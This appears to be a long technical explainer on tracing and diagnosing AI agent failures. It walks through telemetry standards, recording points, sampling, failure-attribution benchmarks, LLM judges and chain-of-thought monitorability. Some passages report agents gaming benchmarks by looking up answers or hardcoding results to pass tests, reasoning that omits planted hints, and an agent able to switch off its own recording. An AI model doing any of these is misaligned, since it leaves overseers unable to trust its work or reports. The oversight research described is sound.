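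A span called `invoke_agent` records one run of an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation and the data source as details to record when available. The span's type shows whether the agent usually runs inside the calling program or on a remote service. A span called `execute_tool` records one tool call. In the kettle example, the root span would be `invoke_agent refunds` and the sixth would be `execute_tool issue_refund`. Wang lists further operations for creating an agent, planning and running a workflow. None of these spans contains a model's hidden reasoning.

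The conventions treat message content separately from everything else. Four fields hold the messages sent to the model, the messages it returned, the system prompt and the definitions of the available tools. All four are "opt-in", so software should fill them only when somebody asks it to. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain users' personal data. Holloran describes a setting that controls this, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, which defaults to `NO_CONTENT`. Its other values put the content on spans, on separate events or on both.

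OpenTelemetry hasn't finished these conventions, and their names and structure can still change. According to Wang, the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 so that they could change on a separate schedule from the rest of its work. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the old page. Wang found no official release in the new repository by 21 August, and Holloran reported on 4 December that everything in it still carried the label "Development".

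Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Before that version, software could record every message as a separate event, which made long conversations awkward to search. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. Version 1.41 added counts of reasoning tokens and required the name of each `execute_tool` span to include the tool's name.

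A small change to a field's name can break a chart without causing an error. OpenTelemetry's page in April 2026 called the number of tokens written to a cache `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, while Holloran's December code uses `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. A query for the old name would find nothing in the new data, and the chart might show a cost of zero.

OpenTelemetry tries to limit the disruption by telling makers of older tracing software to keep sending the old names until a user asks for the new ones. Existing charts keep working, but a company that runs both old and new software gets both sets of names at once. Holloran advises staying on one version of the tracing software and avoiding dashboards that would be hard to update with new names.

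Somebody also has to implement the conventions for each framework, the prepared code on which developers build agents. This means finding where recording code can attach, matching the framework's operations to the standard names, and repeating the work when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how engineers gave much of this work to a team of AI agents. The agents write a plan and the code, a program called Weaver checks the resulting telemetry, and engineers review both the plan and the code. Checking the telemetry can confirm that its fields have the right names, but it can't check a step that sends no telemetry.

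### Telemetry in Anthropic's Agent SDK

The Agent SDK shows how these choices work out in a real product. It starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a separate process, and that process does the recording. Its spans have their own names:

- `claude_code.interaction` covers one turn, from receiving a prompt to producing a response.
- `claude_code.llm_request` covers one model call, with the model's name, the latency and the token counts.
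- `claude_code.tool` covers one tool call, with separate spans inside it for waiting for permission and for running the tool.

The separate span for permission shows how much of a four-minute tool call was spent waiting for a person's approval rather than running the tool.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's telemetry stays off until the developer sets `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1` and chooses where to send the data. Traces, which are still in beta, need a second setting. Even then, the software records durations, model names and tool names but omits the content that the agent reads and writes. Braintrust, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI applications, lists three further settings for content: `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS`, `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` and `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`. A shop that switched on telemetry and traces but none of these three would have a record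 of the kettle run without that content.

The SDK passes trace identifiers along automatically. If the shop's program has a span open when it starts the agent, the agent's run appears under that span. The SDK also passes the identifiers to every shell command the agent runs, so a command with its own tracing appears in the right place in the trace. A command without tracing appears as a single step, whatever it did.

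Records can also go missing without anyone noticing. When the collector is unreachable or rejects the data, the agent keeps running and the software, by default, drops the telemetry without reporting an error to the application. This default is sensible because customers shouldn't lose service when a recording system is down. However, an investigator who finds an empty record may not know whether there was no activity or the collector's address was mistyped. Developers can turn on a diagnostic setting that reports export errors.

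The software holds finished spans in a buffer and sends them every five seconds. It sends metrics every 60 seconds. If something kills the process, the buffered data is lost. Suppose the software sent a batch 5.0 seconds into the kettle run and the machine failed at 8.0 seconds. The database would contain the retrieval, the first model call and the order lookup, but not the second model call and the refund, which had finished but were still in the buffer. The record would show an agent that looked up an order and stopped, although the customer had received the money.

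A normal exit carries less risk because the software tries to send any remaining data. It allows only a short time for this, so a slow collector can still cause losses. Developers can shorten the intervals for brief tasks. Anthropic also notes that spans for failed or aborted requests may lack token counts, so totals taken from traces can understate actual usage.

### Traces recorded by the provider

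Since October 2026, Anthropic has given customers access to traces that it records on its own side. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta on 14 October for direct model calls, its software libraries and Managed Agents, which are agents that Anthropic hosts. The announcement names a dozen products that can receive the traces, including Datadog, Grafana Cloud and Honeycomb. Daws (2026), in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*, reported another destination three weeks later. This range of products is good evidence that vendors have adopted the format, but it doesn't show how many customers turn tracing on.

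Customers can record in two places. According to Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies based on Anthropic's documentation, each covers things that the other misses:

| | In the customer's code | On Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Which applications it covers | Those that use an Anthropic library | Any that call the model directly on Anthropic's platform |
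| Tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search | No | Yes |
| Tools run on the customer's side by Anthropic's library | Yes | No |
| Models reached through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | Yes | No |

Customers who use both get a combined trace. In the kettle run, the order lookup and the refund happen in the shop's own software. Anthropic's side of the trace would show the three model calls, with gaps between them where the tools ran. It couldn't show directly whether the refund service had moved any money.

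Anthropic's default is "Metadata only", and customers have to choose "Full content" to export prompts and responses. Full content would partly fill the gaps, because the input to each model call includes the results of earlier tool calls. The shop would then see what its refund service had returned to the model, though that result could be wrong.

In its announcement, Anthropic advises customers to review an agent's traces and "widen its access as it proves reliable". With the default setting, a customer would judge reliability from durations, token counts and technical errors, so the kettle run would count in the agent's favour.

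### Recording from outside the application

*AgentTrace*, the framework with three "surfaces" for an agent's records, collects them from inside the application, where the recording code can also track which step started which. This makes the record depend on the program it describes, so an agent with permission to change its own settings or files might switch the recording off.

A company can instead record model calls at a gateway, a program through which its applications send requests to models. Each team then doesn't have to write its own recording code. According to Wang, a gateway can record the model requested, the model that answered, the latency, the tokens and the outcome. But it can't record planning, searches or tools that run within the application, or any call that bypasses the gateway.

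Operators can also collect metrics and traces from within the operating system. The Linux feature eBPF lets small programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, when a chosen event occurs, such as a network connection opening. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of its eBPF instrumentation on 30 October. It collects metrics and traces from running Linux applications without changes to their source code, starting with request rates, errors, latency and which services depend on which.

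For the kettle run, such a tool could show that the agent contacted the model provider, the order database and the refund service, and how long each took to respond. It can also cover programs whose developers did not add tracing. If an agent ran a script that contacted an unfamiliar server, a record from the operating system could include the connection even if the agent's own trace contained only "ran a shell command". But these records don't show the reasons for a request, so a request to the refund service looks the same whether the agent relied on the new policy or the old one. If the policy was already in the agent's memory, reading it would produce no network traffic.

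TRUFFLD records data at a still lower level, from the hardware that runs the model. This data may explain why the second model call took 3.0 seconds and the third only 1.8, but it doesn't include the subject matter of the calls, such as kettles or refunds.

| Where the recording happens | What it can show about the kettle run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The retrieved policy, the written reasoning and the refund request | Steps that nobody instrumented |
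| At a gateway | The three model calls | Tools that run within the application |
| In the operating system | Contact with the model, the database and the refund service | Why the agent made each request |
| In the inference hardware | Why one model call was slower than another | Everything about the customer and the order |

Records from two points in a system are more useful than twice as much detail from one, because an engineer can check them for contradictions. If the operating system's records show a connection to the refund service and the agent's trace shows no refund, the trace is incomplete or the connection had another purpose. To compare the records, an engineer needs a shared identifier, or clocks that agree closely enough to match events by time.

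### Sampling and the cost of storage

A busy company may keep only some of its traces, which is called sampling. The simplest method decides whether to keep a trace when the run begins. Software that follows OpenTelemetry should therefore supply a few fields as soon as it opens a span, including the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address, so that a sampling rule can use them. The flags in the Trace Context line carry the decision to other services, because a trace would be missing many spans if each service decided separately.

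At that moment nobody knows how the run will end. If the shop keeps traces of a random 1% of its runs and the old policy causes 40 wrong refunds, the chance that it keeps none of those 40 traces is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. At 10%, the chance falls to 1.5%, but the shop would still have only about four of the 40 traces. That may be enough to find the cause but not to work out which customers received money by mistake.

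With the other method, a company decides whether to keep a run after it has finished. It can keep every run that failed or took unusually long, plus a small random share of the rest. This works well for technical faults, but it would keep the kettle run only by chance, because that run was quick and had no errors. Keeping every run with a refund would have included it, and for an agent that spends money, that seems better than a rule based on errors.

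Message content takes up most of the space. Each model call receives the conversation so far, and the field for input messages holds all of it. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, n calls store a total of 1,000 × n(n+1)/2 input tokens. Fifty calls therefore store 1,275,000 tokens, although the final conversation is only 50,000 tokens long. Tool definitions add to this, and OpenTelemetry recommends against recording them by default because they can be large. Holloran adds that prompts can exceed many databases' size limits for a single field. He describes a pattern for production systems, taken from the specification, in which the application uploads the content to separate storage.

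Metrics are much cheaper, and Claude Code users can limit the metrics' cardinality by choosing which fields to attach. In mid-October, Anthropic's pricing page listed no charge for exporting traces, according to Digital Matters, though the company that receives the traces may charge by volume.

The metrics that are easiest to collect may not include the information a team needs. Tech Adventures in Business Central's *"Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus" is not telemetry* (2026), a developer's account of introducing coding agents to a team, describes built-in analytics that showed how many people used plugins but not which plugins they used. The developer first wrote his own recording code, but he would have had to update it whenever a tool renamed an event, so he discarded it when he found that the tools already produced OpenTelemetry data.

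### Personal data in traces

Customers tell a refund agent their names and addresses, and sometimes much more. A trace with full content copies all this into another database, where different people may be able to read it. Holloran thinks a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than its main database. Digital Matters advises web agencies to leave full-content recording off until a client has agreed in writing to send prompts and responses to the vendor.

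A collector can reduce the problem by changing the data before it leaves the company. The developer who introduced coding agents to his team placed one between the tools and the database to filter and hash the data. Hashing replaces a value such as an email address with a fixed code, so an analyst can count how often the same person appears without seeing who it is. Plain hashing gives little protection in a small team, because anyone with a list of addresses can compute the codes and match them. Free text is harder to clean, because a filter can remove anything that looks like a card number but may miss sensitive information in ordinary words, such as a customer's message that "I'm in hospital and my sister will collect the parcel."

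Removing identities from the records also removes evidence of whom the agent was acting for. By default, the Agent SDK labels its events with the credential that the application uses to call Anthropic, which is the same for all the shop's customers. To trace a refund to a customer, the shop has to attach a customer identifier to each run. Anthropic suggests doing this to produce an audit trail for each user. Because this trail connects actions to people, the shop has to protect it like its other customer records.

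Telemetry meant mainly for auditing can record more text. Companies that use Anthropic's Claude add-in for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook can send its records to their own collector. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes a full trail that includes prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents. According to Anthropic, each turn of a conversation produces a tree of spans, with a separate span for every file that a user uploads. These records can give an auditor the text that the Agent SDK leaves out by default, but anyone who breaks into the collector gets that text too.

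Anthropic warns that some databases shorten or drop fields that are too large, and that any span the database drops is missing from the audit trail. Spans with the longest documents and conversations are most at risk, so the missing spans are not a random sample.

A company can look for gaps in its traces by comparing them with someone else's count. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a reporting service, launched in beta on 29 October 2026, that gives token usage and cost by model, workspace, access key and user. If the shop's traces account for 9 million tokens in a day and Anthropic's report shows 10 million, some calls are missing from the traces or the two counts use different methods. The comparison wouldn't identify the missing calls. It also wouldn't reveal that a refund's span was missing if the record of the model call had reached the database before the span was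 lost. To find that gap, the shop would have to check its traces against the payments in its own accounts.

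## Tests of whether traces reveal failures and their causes

In the software sense, a system is observable if people can work out from its records what went wrong. A complete trace doesn't guarantee this. In the kettle run, for example, every step succeeded, but finding the mistake required knowledge that wasn't in the trace. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents share a task, 75% of failures likewise raised no error signal and were noticed only when somebody inspected the output.

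Several research groups have measured how well people and programs find these faults. They collect traces, ask experts to label what went wrong and where, and check whether a language model produces the same labels.

### Locating errors in a trace

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) assembled 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format. The traces come from agents working on GAIA, whose questions require web searches and several steps of reasoning, and SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in open-source software. Four annotators with experience of software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans. Each trace took nearly two hours to label and check.

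Reviewers changed about 5% of the spans they checked. Deshpande and colleagues treat this as evidence of high agreement, but the reviewers started from somebody else's labels, so the low rate of changes doesn't show that two people working separately would have marked the same errors.

The models had to return a list of errors, each with its span, its category and the evidence for it. There are more than 20 categories, such as "Tool Selection Errors" and "Goal Deviation". Under the strictest score, joint accuracy, an error counts only if both the span and the category match a human label. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models, scored 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the models couldn't process them.

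Those scores belong to models from early 2025 or before. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tried GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark in two ways:

| Judge | What it reads | Right span, GAIA | Joint accuracy, GAIA | Right span, SWE-bench | Joint accuracy, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Whole trace | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
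| GPT-5.4 (2026) | Whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | One span at a time, plus checks on each agent's run | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

When GPT-5.4 was given the whole trace, it did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro had a year earlier. It did far better when it scored each span separately, for example on whether the reasoning was sound and whether a tool call achieved its purpose. Another model call then mapped its findings to TRAIL's categories.

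The gain should be discounted somewhat. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and they were testing their own method. Their joint accuracy is the share of the judge's reported errors that match a label, so missed errors don't lower it. The gap was much narrower on weighted F1 (where 1 is perfect), which penalizes missed categories but ignores location: 0.55 against 0.43 on GAIA, and 0.70 against 0.50 on SWE-bench. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, which may do better with either method.

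Some of TRAIL's labels are also questionable. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. Madvil and colleagues found that the annotators assigned the error to the tool's span at steps 4 and 5 but to the model's span at steps 6 and 7, although the mistake was the same each time. A judge that consistently assigned it to the model's span would have scored lower.

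TRAIL's annotators did not check facts outside the trace. They would have had no reason to mark the old returns policy as an error, so even a perfect score on TRAIL wouldn't show that a judge could find the fault in the kettle run.

### Naming the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set a narrower task. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts named one responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. This took them 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

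The main tests used GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, or decided which half of the log contained the mistake and kept halving. Averaged equally over the four test conditions, the results were:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
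| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the step was therefore barely better than guessing, which did fairly well because many of the logs had ten steps or fewer. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, on the longer logs. When reading one step at a time, o1 found the right step in 13.8% of cases, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o. R1 did worse than GPT-4o in three of four comparisons.

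The judges' verdicts were more useful in aggregate. For the one system with enough failures to compare, all three methods identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible, as the experts had. A team deciding which agent to fix first could use that result even though the judge is often wrong about a particular run.

These scores are also from 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models. Newer work mostly measures whether judges agree. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges, each labeling the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346. People settled the remaining 384. Judges can all make the same mistake, and if each failure has a single root cause, at least one judge is wrong whenever they disagree.

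Experts don't always agree on what caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators labelled failures independently before discussing them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that repeated answers from GPT-5.1 disagreed with each other much as human experts did. It treats the disagreement as a range of reasonable views and scores models on how they rank the possible steps.

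Researchers can avoid arguing over labels by causing the failure themselves. AIOpsLab, a framework from Microsoft Research and several universities, does this with ordinary cloud software. According to *RIVA* (2026), AIOpsLab runs a set of services, injects a fault, generates traffic and exports the telemetry. An AI agent then has to detect the fault, locate it, diagnose the cause and repair it. Sisodia reports that agents with the same metrics, logs and traces varied widely in diagnostic accuracy, and concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting telemetry. The typical faults, such as a crashed program or a misconfigured network, probably leave clearer signs than a refund based on the wrong document.

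### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model whose prompt contains the task, some or all of the trace, and definitions of the faults to look for. It returns a verdict, usually with the fault's location and a quotation as evidence. It can check thousands of traces that nobody has time to read, but a team that relies on it needs to know how often it is wrong.

The usual method is to compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, did this for MAST, a list of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. Six experts took part in the project, and the full collection has 1,642 traces, most of them labelled by a judge based on o1. The judge agreed with human labels 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by luck:

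κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's kappa was 0.77, which implies that p_e was about 74%. Most of the 14 faults are probably absent from any given trace, so a judge can reach high agreement just by answering "no". Three human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other, but on only 15 traces.

Failures that the judge misses are harder to count. For *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro searched 1,828 traces for failures, and two people independently audited 45 of those traces. The two people found 21 failures that Gemini had missed, in 11 of the traces. Only five of the 21 were on both people's lists, so the people missed some too. If each person found 13, the standard estimate of the total is 13 × 13 / 5, or about 34, which would leave 13 that nobody noticed. This estimate is probably too low, because some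 failures are hard for everyone to see.

Rare faults make the problem worse. Suppose the shop issues 10,000 refunds, of which 100 are wrong, and its judge catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It flags 90 wrong refunds and 495 correct ones, so only 15% of its alarms are real. Staff who check the alarms will soon learn this, but they won't learn about the ten wrong refunds the judge missed. If they read 500 randomly chosen unflagged runs, they have about a 58% chance of finding none of the ten.

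A judge can also be consistent and wrong. *Transect* (2026), a paper on very long agent runs, notes that reliability doesn't establish validity, which needs separate evidence such as labels that experts produced independently. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found automatic detectors whose output was correct under their own rules but misleading about the trace. For instance, a rule that flags repeated tool calls would correctly flag the shop's agent for repeating an order lookup after a timeout, even though the retry isn't a fault.

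A judge's verdict also depends on what it is given to read. *MAESTRO* describes how a judge may pass a failed run because the correct answer appears somewhere in the history. In Who&When, telling the judge the correct answer usually helped. It raised the step-by-step method's accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure from 15% to 26% on the shorter logs, but lowered it from 9% to 7% on the longer ones. A shop handling live complaints seldom has a correct answer to give the judge.

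### What benchmark scores had hidden

Benchmark results normally show only whether the agent succeeded. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They kept every log and searched some of them with Docent, a tool from Transluce. A Docent user describes a behaviour, and a language model reads the transcripts and flags the ones that match. The main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks.

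Some agents succeeded without doing the intended work. In eight cases, agents working on a web research benchmark found its answers online instead of doing the research. In other cases, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code so that it would pass the tests.

The scores also did not distinguish between kinds of failure. An agent that gives up on a web task scores zero, and so does one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting it. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong card. They also found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so the scores partly reflected the test environment.

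The agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, had real test questions among the examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they threw the results out.

The researchers validated Docent by reading a sample of the logs it had flagged. This estimates how many of the flags were correct but not how many cases Docent missed, so the eight cases of looked-up answers are best read as a minimum.

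In the logs, agents that checked their own work, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. The checking may not have caused the success, since an agent that is already close to a solution has more to check.

### The step that looks wrong and the step that mattered

The step where an error first appears may not be the one that needed to change to prevent the failure. In the kettle run, the first action that visibly breaks the shop's rules is the model's request for a refund. But the model was correctly applying the policy it had received from the old document, which had entered the run three steps earlier.

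Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the run that would have followed if one agent had acted correctly at step t. The mistake at step t is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause. Two qualify in the kettle run, because the refund would not have gone out if either the search had returned the current policy or the model had refused. The search mistake came first, so it counts as the cause. Someone's failure to delete the old policy can't count, because it happened outside the run.

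The definition gives odd results when a failure has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the agent had searched twice, found the old policy both times, and would have paid if either search allowed it. Correcting only one search would not prevent the payment, so neither would be decisive, and the definition would attribute the failure to the model's request.

A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues assume the later actions in τ′ are adjusted to be correct too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in almost any failed run decisive, even a harmless one, because all the actions after it are then correct. Their experts avoided this by looking for the most serious mistakes. But they only read logs and did not rerun the systems, so Who&When's labels are expert opinions about what would have happened.

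### Replay and repeated reruns

An engineer can test such an opinion by running the agent again from the step in question. Interpretability researchers use the same logic when they change a model's activations. For an agent, it works like this:

1. Restore what the agent had at that step, including its text, its tools and the state of any files and databases.
2. Change one thing, such as replacing the old policy with the current one.
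3. Let the run continue to the end and record whether it fails.
4. Repeat this many times, and do the same number of reruns from the same point without the change.

Restoring the tools for a rerun is difficult. Calling a live refund service again would issue a second refund, so the engineer needs a test copy. Recorded results are safer, but they cover only the calls that the original agent made, and a changed run may make different ones. The model can also change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind a model's name without notice.

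Researchers have begun to automate the procedure. Madvil and colleagues mention AgenTracer, which uses counterfactual replay, and Famas, which compares repeated runs. Both start from runs already known to have failed, so neither can be used on the kettle run until the shop notices the mistake.

One rerun proves little because software usually picks tokens at random. If a run fails 40% of the time from a given point, an engineer who makes a useless change and reruns it once has a 60% chance of seeing it succeed. Since engineers mostly investigate runs that failed, many of their reruns will look like improvements whatever they change. Ten successes in a row would be good evidence that the change helped, because a useless change would produce them only 0.6% of the time. But if the run normally fails only 5% of the time, it takes 59 successes in a row before the chance of a useless change producing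 them drops below 5%.

The reruns without the change matter just as much, because 19 refusals in 20 reruns with the current policy mean little if the shop's agent also refuses in 18 of 20 with the old one. Detecting small differences takes many runs. With 20 reruns on each side, a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 20% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it. With 200 on each side, the standard error is 4.5 points.

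Engineers can also test a diagnosis on the whole system. Cemri and colleagues found failures in the traces of ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together, changed the system to address them, and reran it on its tasks. This can show whether a fix helps overall, but not what caused any one failure.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, offers a tool for controlled comparisons of this kind. TRACE changes one part of an agent's set-up at a time, such as the system prompt, the tools or what the agent remembers about the user, and repeats each version because a single run is only one draw from a distribution. It can also give tools fixed results, so that every run sees the same search results. During each run it records:

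- the system prompt and the complete text assembled before each model call
- the exact request sent to the model's provider
- every tool definition and tool call
- which memories the software selected, how it worded them, where it inserted them and any changes to them
- changes to files in the agent's workspace

It also records the model requested and the model the provider reports using. An investigator can therefore check what information the agent had at each step without inferring it from the answer.

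Hagar used TRACE to test whether a one- or two-sentence memory about the user changes which sources an agent cites. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, each with ten fixed search results. Each model answered each question ten times with each of nine memories and ten times with no memory, for a total of 3,000 runs. Hagar paired each run that had a memory with one that had none but used the same model, question and order of results.

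When the memory named a publisher the user liked, the share of answers with that publisher among the first three citations rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect. When the memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing false or conspiratorial claims in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article. Hagar used open-source agent software for these tests, and commercial products may behave differently.

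Reading transcripts one by one would probably not have revealed any of this, since an answer that cites a particular newspaper looks ordinary. GPT-6.1 Sol placed a right-leaning publisher among the first three citations in 78% of answers when the publisher was in the memory, compared with 24% without the memory. If the memory never discouraged a citation, it caused about 54 of every 78 such placements with the memory present, but it is impossible to tell which ones, even from TRACE's complete records.

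## The model's own account: written reasoning and stated confidence

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. In the kettle run, the second model call might have written "Bought 45 days ago, the policy allows 60, so a refund is fine" before producing the refund request. Tracing software can store this text, which is good evidence of what the model wrote, but people usually read it to find out why the model acted as it did. In this section, "observability" means how well someone can work out a model's behaviour, and the reasons for it, from what the model writes about itself.

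Written reasoning has an advantage over an explanation requested afterwards, because each token becomes input for the tokens that follow and can affect the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud and suggests that, at best, the text could serve as "a sort of thought logging". This applies only to systems that reason this way, because in other systems a requested chain of thought plays no part in the computation it describes.

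*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a structural reason to expect useful content in a model's written reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers and can return to the lower ones only through a written token. This limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out without writing anything, a limit called its opaque serial depth. Any longer series of steps has to pass through the text. Some of the working therefore appears there, but the incriminating part may still be missing, and a person may not be able to understand what is written.

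### Faithful and monitorable accounts

An account is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this down into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: changing a step of the reasoning would change the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the reasoning and not from some unstated factor.
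- Completeness: the text discloses every critical cause.
- Soundness: the steps meet the relevant standard, such as logic or the law.

The last condition, soundness, is an awkward fit because a model could reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly required, but then count all four conditions as jointly necessary.

An account is monitorable if a monitor, usually another model, can use it to predict some property of the agent's behaviour. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) use long multiplication to show how monitorability differs from faithfulness. A model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 may leave that step out, which makes the text slightly unfaithful, but a monitor that also knows it can still follow the working. Conversely, the text may contain the relevant information but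 the monitor may be unable to understand it. Guan and colleagues care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability, because they consider it too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure.

A monitor with access to the shop's current 30-day limit could stop the refund after finding "bought 45 days ago" in the model's reasoning, even if the customer's polite tone had also influenced the model and the reasoning didn't mention it.

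### Experiments with planted hints

The best-known test of faithfulness plants a hint and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set it up like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Pick one of the other answers at random and ask again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
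3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have a second model check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, count the reasoning as unfaithful.

Under greedy decoding, the hint is the only thing that changed between the two runs, so it must have caused the switch.

Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In most cases, then, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer but no mention of the planted answer that had produced it. A shop could have the same problem if a customer wrote "your colleague has already approved this" and the agent paid a refund because of that claim, while its reasoning cited only the returns policy.

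How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single percentage for a model therefore doesn't mean much without a list of the hints used.

Zaman and Srivastava object that the test labels accounts unfaithful when they are only incomplete. When they ran it on three small models, it classed at least 80% of the switched answers as unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

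Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra attempts barely helped when hints were hidden in metadata or marked by black squares. They interpret the rise as evidence of incompleteness, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. Someone reading a trace sees only one attempt.

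Their causal analysis is more persuasive. It separates the hint's effect through the written reasoning from the effect that bypasses it, and shows that some of the effect passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They conclude only that failing to mention the hint doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful. That seems right, but it doesn't much help someone who needs to know whether the professor's opinion swayed the answer.

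### OpenAI's evaluations of monitorability

OpenAI's researchers asked how much a monitor could predict. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues introduced 13 evaluations, which Sisodia describes under three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's environment and test whether a monitor can detect the effect on behaviour from the reasoning.
- Process evaluations test whether a valid route to the solution is visible when the model gets the right answer.
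- Outcome-property evaluations test whether a monitor can identify some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on coding tests.

The score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good runs that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of bad runs and leaves 90% of good runs unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

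Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict, which would otherwise be easy when bad runs are rare. But the score doesn't show what share of alarms are false. The judge that checked the shop's 10,000 refunds would score 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, although only 15% of its alarms were real.

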